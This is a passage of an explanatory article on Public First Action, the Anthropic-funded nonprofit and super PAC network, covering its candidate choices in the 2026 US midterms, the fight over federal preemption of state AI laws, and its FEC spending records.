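# Candidates backed by Public First Action, the Anthropic-funded group, in the 2026 US midterms

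## Public First Action, Anthropic's donation and the dispute over state AI laws

Public First Action is an American nonprofit that campaigns for legal safeguards on artificial intelligence (AI). Two former members of Congress, the Oklahoma Democrat Brad Carson and the Utah Republican Chris Stewart, founded it in November 2025. In the 2026 midterms, the nonprofit and its three affiliated political committees supported candidates of both parties who favoured such safeguards. Its best-known donor is Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, which gave it $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic barred the group from spending the first gift on federal elections, though much of the press took it for campaign money.

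The group grew out of a dispute over who should regulate AI in the United States. Several states have passed AI laws, but Congress has not passed a general one. A federal law or action can override state law on the same subject, which is called preemption. Much of the AI industry wants this, arguing that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies down. Opponents fear that Congress would override the state laws and put little in their place.

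### The attempts to override state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 to pass a budget bill that would have barred states from passing or enforcing AI regulations for ten years. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the moratorium covered state laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI systems in interstate commerce but exempted laws that impose criminal penalties.

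Senate Republicans were moving the bill through reconciliation, a budget procedure that avoids the filibuster, and the Byrd Rule keeps out of such bills anything that mainly concerns matters other than the budget. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore tied the moratorium to federal broadband grants. His version required states to observe a "temporary pause" on AI rules to stay eligible for additional grants, according to Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed it. So did the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Cruz then agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to halve the moratorium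 to five years and exempt some state laws. The deal collapsed, Blackburn joined the effort to remove the moratorium, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

That margin overstates the opposition. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep the provision, so Cruz, its sponsor, must have voted to remove it once the deal had failed. The idea survived the vote, and in November President Trump asked Congress to put a federal AI standard into the annual defence bill or pass one separately. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, led a late push to use the defence bill, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. On 2 December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, told reporters that the bill "wasn't the best place" for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

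Nine days later Trump acted without Congress and signed Executive Order 14365. A president cannot repeal state laws, so the order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), tells federal officials to try other ways of limiting them. The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" ones, and states on the list would lose access to part of the federal broadband money, a penalty much like the one Cruz had tried to impose. Trump also told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, to explain when existing federal law overrides state rules that require AI models to alter truthful outputs. White House advisers were to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt state AI laws, except those on child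 safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI.

A year later, none of this had become a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) noted. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no power to preempt state law. Colorado's governor had already signed a milder replacement for the act in May, before a court ruled on it, while the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were both suing over it.

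The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November 2026, one of its two sponsors, the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws stand, a decision that now falls to the Congress elected that month.

### Leading the Future

Eight weeks after the Senate vote of July 2025, investors and executives in the AI industry launched Leading the Future, a super PAC. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates but may not give them money or coordinate with their campaigns (SiliconANGLE, 2025). It must name its donors. It mostly buys advertising that urges a vote for or against a candidate. Such spending is called an independent expenditure when it is not coordinated with any campaign.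 In federal races, the committee reports these expenditures to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), so outsiders can follow them race by race.

The network launched with a budget of $100 million (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*). Its main backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with support from the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity. According to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million. By the spring of 2026 the network said it had raised more than $140 million in all (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*). It spends through two affiliates, Think Big for Democrats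 and American Mission for Republicans. A nonprofit offshoot, Build American AI, advertises for federal instead of state regulation (Axios, 2025, *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*).

Leading the Future's founders wanted it to be the "political and policy center of gravity for the AI industry", according to a press release published by Georgia CEO as *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025). Gage writes that the beliefs behind it are that AI will bring abundance, that regulation entrenches incumbents and helps China, and that one federal law should preempt state laws. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had both supported the ten-year moratorium. Still, the network does not oppose every state law. It supported the final version of New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, after Governor Kathy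 Hochul obtained lighter reporting duties and smaller penalties, according to an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Lieu, a California Democrat.

Its model was Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC. In 2024 Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary and helped to unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a crypto sceptic. The blogger danieleth writes in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape* that the ads in such campaigns don't mention the donors' issue. They praise or attack a candidate over healthcare or inflation, and are meant to warn other politicians against opposing the industry. A candidate can therefore win or lose without voters having thought about AI, which matters when interpreting any election result in this field.

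### The nonprofit and its super PACs

Carson and Stewart set up their groups as a direct response. At the launch they planned to raise $50 million for candidates "committed to defending the public interest", according to the press release quoted in Slashdot's *Two Former US Congressmen Announce Fundraising for Candidates Supporting AI Regulation*. Carson already led Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit founded in late 2023 that advises policymakers on AI. Stewart came from the other side of the debate, and when the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, started an AI programme, he said its approach was inspired by the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. When he founded the new group, Stewart argued that government had failed to act on earlier technologies and should not make "the same missteps" with AI, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic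 CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*.

The founders expected to have less money than Leading the Future but thought they could manage with it. Carson pointed to polls in which large majorities wanted guardrails on AI. Danieleth argued that the smaller spender gets more for each dollar, because the first ads in a primary make a candidate's name known, while later ones must change the minds of people who already have a view. That is plausible for an obscure primary, but the advantage is much smaller where the other side has already spent millions shaping voters' views of the candidate.

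The two camps are closer on preemption than their advertising suggests. Carson told a reporter that if Washington produced a "comprehensive federal approach to these problems", preemption would be a natural part of the constitutional order. Both camps therefore accept a single set of national rules in principle, but they disagree about how strict it must be and whether states should keep their laws until it exists.

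Public First Action is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that may do some election work and generally need not disclose its donors. Three super PACs work alongside it, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*, part of a website that tracks political money. Jobs and Democracy PAC, led by Carson, supports Democrats. Defending Our Values PAC, led by Stewart, supports Republicans. The third, called simply Public First, is bipartisan and passes much of its money to the other two.

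A donor who wants to stay anonymous can give to the nonprofit, Public First Action, which can then transfer money to a super PAC such as Jobs and Democracy PAC. The super PAC must report the transfer, but its filing names Public First Action rather than the donor. It then buys ads and reports them as independent expenditures. In the second quarter of 2026, the nonprofit sent Jobs and Democracy PAC nearly $10 million this way, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The Public First super PAC, which discloses its donors, added $3.3 million. Critics object to the secrecy of donations made through the nonprofit, for example in Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*.

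The nonprofit also advertises under its own name. It cannot make election work its primary activity, which lawyers usually take to mean that such work must stay below half of its spending. But an ad can praise a politician without counting as election work. In one ad, the group said that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked viewers to call him about AI safeguards, without mentioning voting. In July 2026 the group announced a $15 million project for Republican lawmakers who had backed AI guardrails, including Senators Josh Hawley and Tom Cotton, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*.

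### Anthropic's two donations

Anthropic (2026) announced its first $20 million on 12 February. The company gave two kinds of danger as its reason: people could misuse AI for cyberattacks or to make weapons, and powerful systems could act against their users' intentions. It cited a poll in which 69 percent of Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, and complained that "vast resources have flowed to political organizations that oppose these efforts". Public First Action, it wrote, would work with politicians of any party who shared four priorities:

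- transparency from the companies that build the most powerful models
- a strong federal framework, with no preemption of state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards
- export controls on AI chips
- targeted rules against AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks

The announcement did not say whether the money could pay for campaigning, and reporters assumed that it could. Birnbaum wrote in Bloomberg's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* that the gift would strengthen the fight against Leading the Future. A Reuters report published in The Star, *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026), also tied the gift to candidates. In April, Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* corrected this, quoting a spokesperson who said Anthropic had "restricted its donation from being used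 to influence federal elections". The company disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the law that bars government contractors from making political contributions. Transformer judged that the silence had probably helped Public First Action, because the group appeared to rival Leading the Future without having to spend as much.

Public First Action said on 30 June that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had given nothing beyond its first donation, which would put the company's share at a quarter at most.

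Three weeks later, on 21 July, Anthropic (2026) announced a second gift of $20 million, bringing its total to $40 million, and gave the progress of its own models as the reason. Earlier in the year its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser, and the company had released it only to a limited set of cyber defenders. Anthropic now argued that transparency was no longer enough and that governments should be able to check companies' safety claims, fine those that break the rules and, as a last resort, block a dangerous model. It also said that neither donation could be used to influence an election for federal, state or local office, which was a broader description of the restriction than its spokesperson had given in April. The inclusion of state and local races matters because the group also supported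 candidates for governor.

Even so, the restriction does not entirely separate Anthropic's money from the elections, because a dollar for public education frees another donor's dollar for campaigning. The tax rule adds to this effect. If election work must stay below half of the nonprofit's spending, $40 million spent on education allows almost $40 million of election spending from other sources. This may not have been planned.

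People at Anthropic also gave directly to the super PACs. Citation Needed lists $3,154,900 under the company's name, but six people gave that money personally. The largest gift was $1 million from the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The same page describes the network as "funded chiefly by" Anthropic, which is inconsistent with both that list and the group's own total.

### The charge of self-interest

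Citation Needed reports that critics say Anthropic "is simply pushing policies that would benefit its business". Regulation could do this if it entrenches incumbents, as Leading the Future's side argues, according to Gage. A large company can afford the lawyers, testers and paperwork that a new law demands, but a start-up may not be able to. Trump's executive order contains a related complaint, that a patchwork of state rules weighs most heavily on start-ups.

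Anthropic answered the charge in its February announcement, writing that the policies were not for its own benefit, since effective governance means "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". It also said that it did not want to hold back smaller developers, and that transparency rules should apply only to companies that build the most powerful models.

That exemption is a good answer for start-ups, but it does not address competition among the largest companies. A firm that already tests its models and publishes the results would spend less to comply with a legal duty to do so than a rival that does not. In July Anthropic also asked for action against "distillation attacks", in which a competitor trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. Such action would protect Anthropic's products fairly directly. On the other hand, a government with the power to block dangerous models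 would probably use it first on the companies at the frontier, including Anthropic. The company plainly has a commercial interest in how these laws turn out, but so do the investors behind Leading the Future, and that interest alone cannot show whether either side's proposals are good.

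## How the group said it chose candidates, and whether its choices fit

Public First Action's launch statement of November 2025, quoted in Urwin's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*, promised to help candidates stand up to people who want to "buy their way out of sensible AI regulation". This was a low bar, since hardly any candidate would admit to opposing sensible regulation. Carson and Stewart gave more definite tests over the following months. In February 2026 the group said it would back 30 to 50 candidates from both parties, in state and federal races. By July Carson was talking about 50 to 60 races, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), though the group had by then backed candidates in only 11.

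### The stated criteria

Carson named two requirements for candidates in Roll Call's *Brad Carson’s latest role puts him in the fight over AI* (2026). They should believe that "we shouldn't sell our best chips to China" and that AI needs "reasonable guardrails". Companies train and run AI models on these chips, and the United States restricts their export to slow China's progress. The chip requirement was a real test for a Republican in January 2026, because a month earlier President Trump had said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a far more powerful chip than the rules had previously allowed.

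Chip controls were also among the four priorities Anthropic listed in February. That same week, the group said it would send a questionnaire to candidates for the House, the Senate, governor and attorney general. According to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026), the questions covered transparency, protecting children, effects on workers, national security, whistleblower protection, and how federal and state policymakers should divide the work. The group also hoped to make AI a standard campaign topic.

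Stewart gave a shorter version in Deseret News' *The national AI policy showdown is being decided in Utah’s backyard* (2026). "It comes down to three things", he said, listing privacy, protecting children and testing models before release. He traced his interest to his years on the House Intelligence Committee, where he had seen the risks of Project Maven, a programme that brought AI into military intelligence.

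These lists overlap only partly. Children's safety is in the questionnaire and in Stewart's three points but not among Anthropic's four. Testing before release is a stricter requirement than transparency, since a developer can be entirely open about a model that nobody outside the company has examined. Carson and Stewart did not say whether a candidate had to satisfy every item or could qualify on one, but their choices suggest that one was often enough.

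The group's position on preemption was conditional. It opposed federal efforts to "freeze state progress", a phrase quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (2026), but Carson had also said that preemption would be natural under a comprehensive federal approach. A candidate who wanted one national law could therefore qualify if the law was strong enough. Leading the Future also says it wants a national framework, so a candidate's support for one doesn't reveal much about how strong a law they want until there is a bill to read.

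Public First Action named the topics of its questionnaire but did not describe a way of scoring candidates or give a pass mark. By contrast, Axios reported in April that Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit backed by the White House adviser David Sacks, planned a scorecard rating lawmakers on their support for Trump's AI agenda. Stewart told Deseret News that his super PAC interviewed candidates about AI legislation before endorsing them, so it may have known more about their views than the public did. Outsiders have to judge the choices by what the candidates had already done in public.

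### Why the group wanted both parties

Stewart called AI regulation "an 80/20 issue", and the group relied on surveys in which 80 percent of voters wanted the government to put guardrails on AI even if that slowed development. Carson told CNBC that everyone "from pro-Trump to anti-Trump" recognised the dangers of releasing powerful models without any government concern. If they were right, the group could find sympathetic candidates in either party and had no reason to limit itself to one.

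Another reason is legislative, since a strong federal AI law would need some Republican votes even under a Democratic majority. Outside the budget procedure that the moratorium's supporters tried to use in 2025, a bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, and neither party has had that many senators for years. Marsha Blackburn's part in defeating the moratorium showed how much even one Republican senator could matter.

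Most primary voters are partisans, and an advertiser has to sound like one of them to reach them. Giving each party its own super PAC made this easier. In *'I got crushed'*, Wieder quotes an ad for Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah that began, "President Trump said it best". That line would have looked odd from a committee that was also paying for Democratic ads in Manhattan. Separate committees also let donors give to one party's candidates without paying for the other's.

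According to Citation Needed, two thirds of the network's spending supported Democrats, but most of that went to one candidate, Alex Bores of New York. Only two of the eight candidates it had spent the most on were Democrats. Its super PACs had also spent against two Republicans, Daniel Franzese in Florida and Briscoe Cain in Texas, and against no Democrats. Both men were running in primaries against Republicans the network supported, so the spending against them is weak evidence of how it judged their views on AI.

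The strategy has a drawback because members of Congress also help decide which party runs their chamber. Steve Scalise, the House Republican leader, told CNBC that overriding state AI laws was "going to be the foundation of anything we do". Every Republican elected to the House, however strongly they supported safeguards, would help keep Scalise's party in charge of the agenda. The group was betting that a sympathetic Republican in the majority would do more to change the party's bills than the extra seat would do to strengthen its leaders. That is more plausible for a senator, who can hold up legislation alone, than for a new member of the House.

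### Candidates with a record on AI itself

The clearest match was Scott Wiener, the California state senator who ran for Nancy Pelosi's old House seat in San Francisco. In 2024 Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to test them for catastrophic risks and keep the ability to shut them down. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later Newsom signed Wiener's SB 53, which requires the biggest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers. SB 53 covers much of the questionnaire, and SB 1047 had included Stewart's idea of testing before release.

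Manny Rutinel, whom Gage lists among the Democrats supported by the network, sponsored Colorado's AI Act as a state representative. The act dealt mainly with discrimination by automated systems in decisions such as hiring and lending, rather than with dangers from the most powerful models. But it was one of the state laws that the Trump administration most wanted to remove, so sponsoring it was strong evidence that Rutinel suited a group opposed to preemption. Bores, a New York assemblyman and the main beneficiary of the network's money, had sponsored the RAISE Act.

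Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri was the best fit among Republicans. In 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill requiring developers to put advanced models through a federal testing programme before deploying them. Hawley was one of the four Republicans in the group's $15 million project of July 2026, but he was not on the ballot that year, so ads about him could reward his support for safeguards but could not help elect a candidate in November.

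Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey had much weaker records than Wiener of supporting strict safeguards. House Democrats set up a commission on AI in December 2025 and made both of them co-chairs with Ted Lieu of California. Foushee had also served on the House's bipartisan AI task force in 2024. But co-chairing the commission doesn't show what either of them thought developers should have to do. Gottheimer had introduced a bill to keep the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek off government devices, which has little to do with the safety of American models. Still, both were likely to have a say in any Democratic bill, so they were sensible choices if the group wanted allies among the people who would write the law.

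### Candidates with a record on chips or state AI policy

Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska met the group's criteria because he supported export controls. When the network began advertising for him in February, it said the ads would promote his support for keeping AI chips away from adversaries such as China, Birnbaum reported. His record matched that description. In December 2025 he and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, had introduced a bill to bar the government for 30 months from licensing sales to China of better AI chips than China could already buy. Trump, a fellow Republican, rejected that position a few days later when he announced the H200 decision.

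Chip controls are an AI policy, and both Carson and Anthropic listed them, but they do not require any American company to test a model or publish a safety plan. A senator could favour them purely to keep ahead of China and see no need for rules at home, a position Leading the Future's supporters would be comfortable with. The same applies to Tom Cotton of Arkansas, another senator in the July project, who had proposed that exported AI chips carry a means of checking their location. Ricketts and Cotton easily met half of the narrow test Carson gave in January.

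Whether Maloy fits is less clear. Utah's legislature had been one of the more active on AI, and early in 2026 the White House blocked an attempt there to require companies to disclose the risks of new models. Maloy acted as a broker between the state's lawmakers and the administration, according to Deseret News. That role required knowledge of the subject, but it doesn't show which side Maloy agreed with. Stewart was "disappointed" by the administration's efforts to prevent state regulation, though he welcomed its later requests for early access to test new models.

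Maloy had been chief legal counsel in Stewart's congressional office and won his seat after he resigned in 2023. Stewart said that the super PAC interviewed her like any other candidate. Her primary opponent, the former state legislator Phil Lyman, had no evidence of illegal coordination but argued that she should have mentioned the group when she supported AI data centres in a debate. Defending Our Values PAC was neutral on data centres, even though they were the part of the AI industry that many Utah voters were arguing about.

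### Candidates with little or no record

Defending Our Values PAC gave more support to Carlos De La Cruz, a Texas Republican, than to any other candidate. De La Cruz, an Air Force veteran and the brother of a congresswoman, had never held elected office, so he had no votes or bills on AI to examine. Alex Mealer, another Texas Republican, was a former Army officer whose best-known campaign had been for the top post in Harris County. Scott Singer had been mayor of Boca Raton, Florida, a job that seldom involves AI regulation.

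The newcomers included Democrats as well as Republicans. Jobs and Democracy PAC supported Bob Brooks, a firefighter and union leader in Pennsylvania, and Brian Poindexter, an ironworker in Ohio. Their backgrounds suited the questions about workers, but neither had made laws on AI.

Having no record doesn't make someone a bad candidate, and a group that considered only experienced legislators would rule out most challengers. Candidates without a record may have given excellent answers in private. But without seeing those answers, nobody outside the group can tell whether a candidate is committed to safeguards or just agreed politely in an interview and then accepted the help.

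The group's criteria did not separate Byron Donalds, a Florida congressman running for governor, from the candidates its opponents wanted. He was the fourth politician in the July project, after Hawley, Cotton and Senator Ashley Moody of Florida, and the Washington Examiner described the project as support for Republicans who had backed guardrails. But Axios had reported in February that Leading the Future was putting $5 million behind his campaign. The two networks fought each other bitterly in Manhattan, yet both advertised for Donalds. Perhaps each hoped to win him over, or neither wanted to leave a likely governor to the other.

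### The test of preemption

Preemption should divide the candidates more clearly than "reasonable guardrails" because Congress has voted on it. In May 2025, the House passed the budget bill with the ten-year moratorium. Every Democrat who voted, including Foushee and Gottheimer, voted against the bill. Maloy and Donalds voted for it, as did Kevin Hern, an Oklahoma congressman whom Defending Our Values PAC later supported for the Senate.

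Three people the group backed had voted for a bill that included a moratorium on the laws it was defending, but this does not necessarily mean they supported the moratorium. The bill also contained Trump's tax cuts and most of his domestic programme, and only two Republicans voted against it. At least one member who voted for it said afterwards that she had not known the moratorium was there.

Ricketts, Hawley, Cotton and Moody all voted to strip the moratorium from the bill, but that is weak evidence that they opposed it, because the moratorium's sponsor voted the same way. Blackburn's record is better evidence because she helped to defeat the provision before the outcome was clear. Even in her case, though, the group's first ad praised a bill meant to enact the national framework that Trump had called for in his order against state AI laws.

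### The criticism of the choices

Some people who wanted strong AI regulation thought the group was wasting its money. In a comment on Transformer's article about the group's donors, one reader accused the group of funding "MAGA conservatives with no real commitments to AI Safety" against more moderate Republicans. The reader, who linked to a longer essay on the same theme, also complained that the group was alienating possible allies on the left by entering contentious primaries. Foushee's race fits that description because her main opponent, county commissioner Nida Allam, was running to her left.

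The charge about commitments is fair to De La Cruz, Mealer and Singer, as far as their public records show. It is unfair to Ricketts unless AI safety excludes chip controls, which is more a question of definition than of his record. The advertising did not help the group's case. Wieder found both networks' ads generic, and voters would not have learned from the ad about Trump and Maloy that it had anything to do with AI.

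The group may also have picked likely winners, though not all of its races were easy. CNBC reported that by early July every candidate it had supported except Bores had won. Several, including Ricketts, Foushee and Maloy, were already in Congress, and a group that backs incumbents will usually have a good record whether or not its money helps. But Foushee had a serious primary challenger, and Ricketts faced a well-known independent, Dan Osborn, in November. The group also backed Bores even though he could easily lose and Leading the Future was spending millions to defeat him.

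When asked about Maloy, Stewart said she had gone through the same interview as everyone else. Carson offered a broader defence in June, saying that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards", Axios reported. If the aim is, as this suggests, to reassure politicians who have already taken a risk, it makes sense to protect an incumbent who would probably have won anyway. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, similarly told Fortune (2026) that both networks' spending was partly about "sending a signal to other politicians", and that those who led a push for regulation could count on Public First Action's support.

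Rewarding candidates for taking risks explains the group's support for Wiener, Bores, Hawley and Ricketts well, but not its support for De La Cruz or Singer, who had taken no such risk. With those two, the group was probably buying goodwill in advance, much as Fairshake had done for cryptocurrency, in the hope that a new member of Congress would remember who had paid for the ads. That can work, but the group has to spend the money before it knows what the candidate will do in office.

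## What the federal spending records show

By 1 December 2026, the network's super PACs had reported spending about $26.4 million for or against 16 candidates for Congress, and 57 percent of that went to support Alex Bores. The committees must report to the FEC soon after an ad comes out, so these filings are the best evidence of whom the network helped in federal races. But they cover less than half of what Public First Action says it spent, and they don't list the people who supplied most of the money.

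### How an ad gets into the records

A super PAC reports each sizeable independent expenditure twice. For most of the year, it must first report to the FEC within 48 hours whenever its spending on an election reaches $10,000. In the last 20 days before the vote, the threshold drops to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours. Both deadlines run from when the ad reaches the public, according to the FEC's *24-hour reports*, so a committee can't delay disclosure by paying its bills late. The committee files these early reports on a form called Schedule E, and FEC rules require it to list the same spending again on the Schedule E of its next regular report.

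Jobs and Democracy PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), filed on 24 April, has three entries for Brian Poindexter, the ironworker running in Ohio's 7th District. All are payments to Bryson Gillette, a firm in Santa Barbara, California: $18,000 for producing an ad, $57,720 for digital advertising and $424,280.63 for television. Beside each payment, the form gives a running total for the race, which rises to $75,720 and then to $500,000.63. Adding up the running totals instead of the payments would count the same money more than once. The final running total equals the sum of the three payments, so these were the first the committee had reported in that race.

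The treasurer also certifies, under penalty of perjury, that the committee did not coordinate the spending with any candidate or party. The form doesn't include the ad's script, so it can't show whether Poindexter's ad mentioned AI.

On 10 June, Jobs and Democracy PAC reported a running total of $3.94 million for Bores, whose primary was on 23 June. It eventually spent $15.03 million on him, so if the running total was right, almost three quarters of the spending came after that report.

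The records contain errors. In its *Response to Request for Additional Information (RFAI)* (2026), Jobs and Democracy PAC answered questions from the FEC about its report for 1 April to 3 June. The committee said it had tightened its procedures after filing 48-hour reports late. It blamed the FEC's software for two other problems. Donated production work for an ad about Bob Brooks was missing from the regular Schedule E, which made the total too low, and an ad purchase that the vendor had refunded in full was still listed, which made it too high.

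Some payments may also be entered twice. Transformer's *All Activity*, a log of individual payments, lists $53,088 for Carlos De La Cruz and $36,346 for Alex Mealer on 20 February, and the same amounts again on 24 February. These could be repeat purchases. Even if they are duplicates, they add less than $90,000, far too little to change the overall picture.

### The candidates and the sums

Jobs and Democracy PAC had made $18.49 million in independent expenditures as of 1 December, and its Republican counterpart, Defending Our Values PAC, had made $7.88 million, according to Transformer's tracker, which totals each committee's filings. The third super PAC, Public First, bought no ads of its own. Transformer's tables don't list the candidates' seats, but most of them appear in Citation Needed's tracker or Gage's guide.

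| Candidate | Party | Seat | Amount | For or against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores | Democrat | New York, 12th District | $15.03 million | For |
| Valerie Foushee | Democrat | North Carolina, 4th District | $1.62 million | For |
| Carlos De La Cruz | Republican | Texas, 35th District | $1.49 million | For |
| Celeste Maloy | Republican | Utah, 3rd District | $998,739 | For |
| Rhett Marques | Republican | Alabama, 2nd District | $959,908 | For |
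| Alex Mealer | Republican | Texas, 9th District | $904,612 | For |
| Scott Singer | Republican | Florida, 25th District | $857,426 | For |
| Kevin Hern | Republican | Oklahoma, Senate | $808,341 | For |
| John Cowan | Republican | Not listed | $758,576 | For |
| Daniel Franzese | Republican | Florida, 25th District | $740,265 | Against |
| Gabe Evans | Republican | Colorado, 8th District | $599,445 | Against |
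| Brian Poindexter | Democrat | Ohio, 7th District | $570,204 | For |
| Colin Allred | Democrat | Texas, 33rd District | $399,676 | For |
| Bob Brooks | Democrat | Pennsylvania, 7th District | $263,250 | For |
| Pete Ricketts | Republican | Nebraska, Senate | $262,625 | For |
| Briscoe Cain | Republican | Texas, 9th District | $98,042 | Against |

The committees spent $17.9 million in support of Democrats, $7.0 million in support of Republicans and $1.4 million against Republicans. Excluding Bores, they spent more to support Republicans ($7.0 million across eight candidates) than Democrats ($2.9 million across four).

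Ricketts had the least support of the eight Republicans, and $250,765 of it came in a single payment on 10 February, nine months before the general election. The cryptocurrency industry spent almost $13.5 million against Dan Osborn, his independent opponent (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). The AI network spent a small fraction of that on the race.

The table also leaves out some politicians whom the group supported. The super PACs reported no spending for Manny Rutinel, only the $599,445 against his opponent, Evans. Scott Wiener does not appear in either committee's table, so any support for him must have been an endorsement or have come from outside the two super PACs. The four Republicans in the group's July advertising project are also missing.

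### The gap between $26.4 million and $63 million

Public First Action says it spent more than $63 million, about $37 million more than its super PACs reported in independent expenditures. The difference should not include ads urging a vote for or against federal candidates, because the nonprofit would have had to disclose any it bought directly. A group that isn't a political committee must report its own independent expenditures once they reach $10,000 for an election, according to the FEC's *48-hour reports for independent expenditure filers*.

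Issue advertising is probably the largest item. The July project alone had an announced budget of $15 million, though the group may not have spent it all. Issue ads of this kind don't urge a vote, so they don't count as independent expenditures. The FEC requires reports on television and radio ads that name a federal candidate shortly before an election, but the same ad run in midsummer may not appear in any federal filing.

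State races account for another part, because the FEC has no authority over elections for governor or state legislature. For example, the group supported Marsha Blackburn for governor of Tennessee. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reported that committees on both sides of the AI debate were spending in the states.

The super PACs' overheads explain very little. Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) puts its operating costs at about $77,000 for the first half of the year, and most of the second-quarter costs were payments to accountants. By 30 September Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent $20.07 million, at least $1.6 million more than its independent expenditures. Some of the difference may be the refunded ad and similar items. These filings do not include the nonprofit's own costs, such as staff and polling.

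The nonprofit could also have made grants to allied nonprofits, which generally wouldn't appear in FEC filings. If the group spent the full $15 million on the July project, and the super PACs' other costs were about $2 million, about $20 million would remain for state races, other issue ads, grants and the nonprofit's own costs. The federal filings don't show how much went to each.

Some of the $63 million may also have been counted twice. The nonprofit gave its super PACs about $24.3 million, which they spent mainly on the ads in the table. If the group added the nonprofit's spending to the super PACs' spending without removing these transfers, the true total would be closer to $39 million. The nonprofit's tax return, which must list total expenses and larger grants, should help settle this, but the 2026 return is not due until 2027.

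The group could have afforded the larger figure. Carson told Axios in April that the nonprofit had more than $50 million in cash, and it raised tens of millions more by the end of July. But its two super PACs that bought ads had only about $1.3 million left between them on 30 September, so any larger campaign for the general election would have needed new transfers from the nonprofit.

### Why the trackers disagree

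Published totals for all AI super PACs differ by several million dollars. Gage cites $72.3 million from Transformer's tracker on 6 November. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, gives $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, citing Molly White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch. Stan's article came out a day before Gage's update, so later filings can't explain its higher total.

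The most likely reason the totals differ is that the trackers include different committees. Transformer's *About This Tracker* describes a "curated set" of committees with known ties to the AI industry, and the tracker's total includes Guardrails Alliance, which campaigns against the industry's political money. White's tracker, part of Citation Needed, classifies spending as AI-aligned or crypto-aligned by its own method. A committee with several interests could easily count in one total but not the other.

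The sources also disagree about individual races. For Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, Gage found $3.2 million from Leading the Future's network in Transformer's data but $4.8 million in press reports. If White's total includes the higher figure, this race would account for about a quarter of the difference between the trackers.

Other counts measure different things. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reported $48 million from the AI safety side alone, including money from individual donors as well as groups. Tech Oversight Project's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026) counted more than $54 million in spending by 12 June, using tax agency data as well as FEC filings. Ten days later, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* reported $47.1 million in independent expenditures.

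These disagreements matter much less for the Public First network. Transformer and Citation Needed give the same amounts for Maloy, Marques, Singer, Hern and Franzese. Both use the same FEC filings, so the match confirms that they copied the data correctly but can't reveal errors in the committees' reports.

### Who paid for the ads

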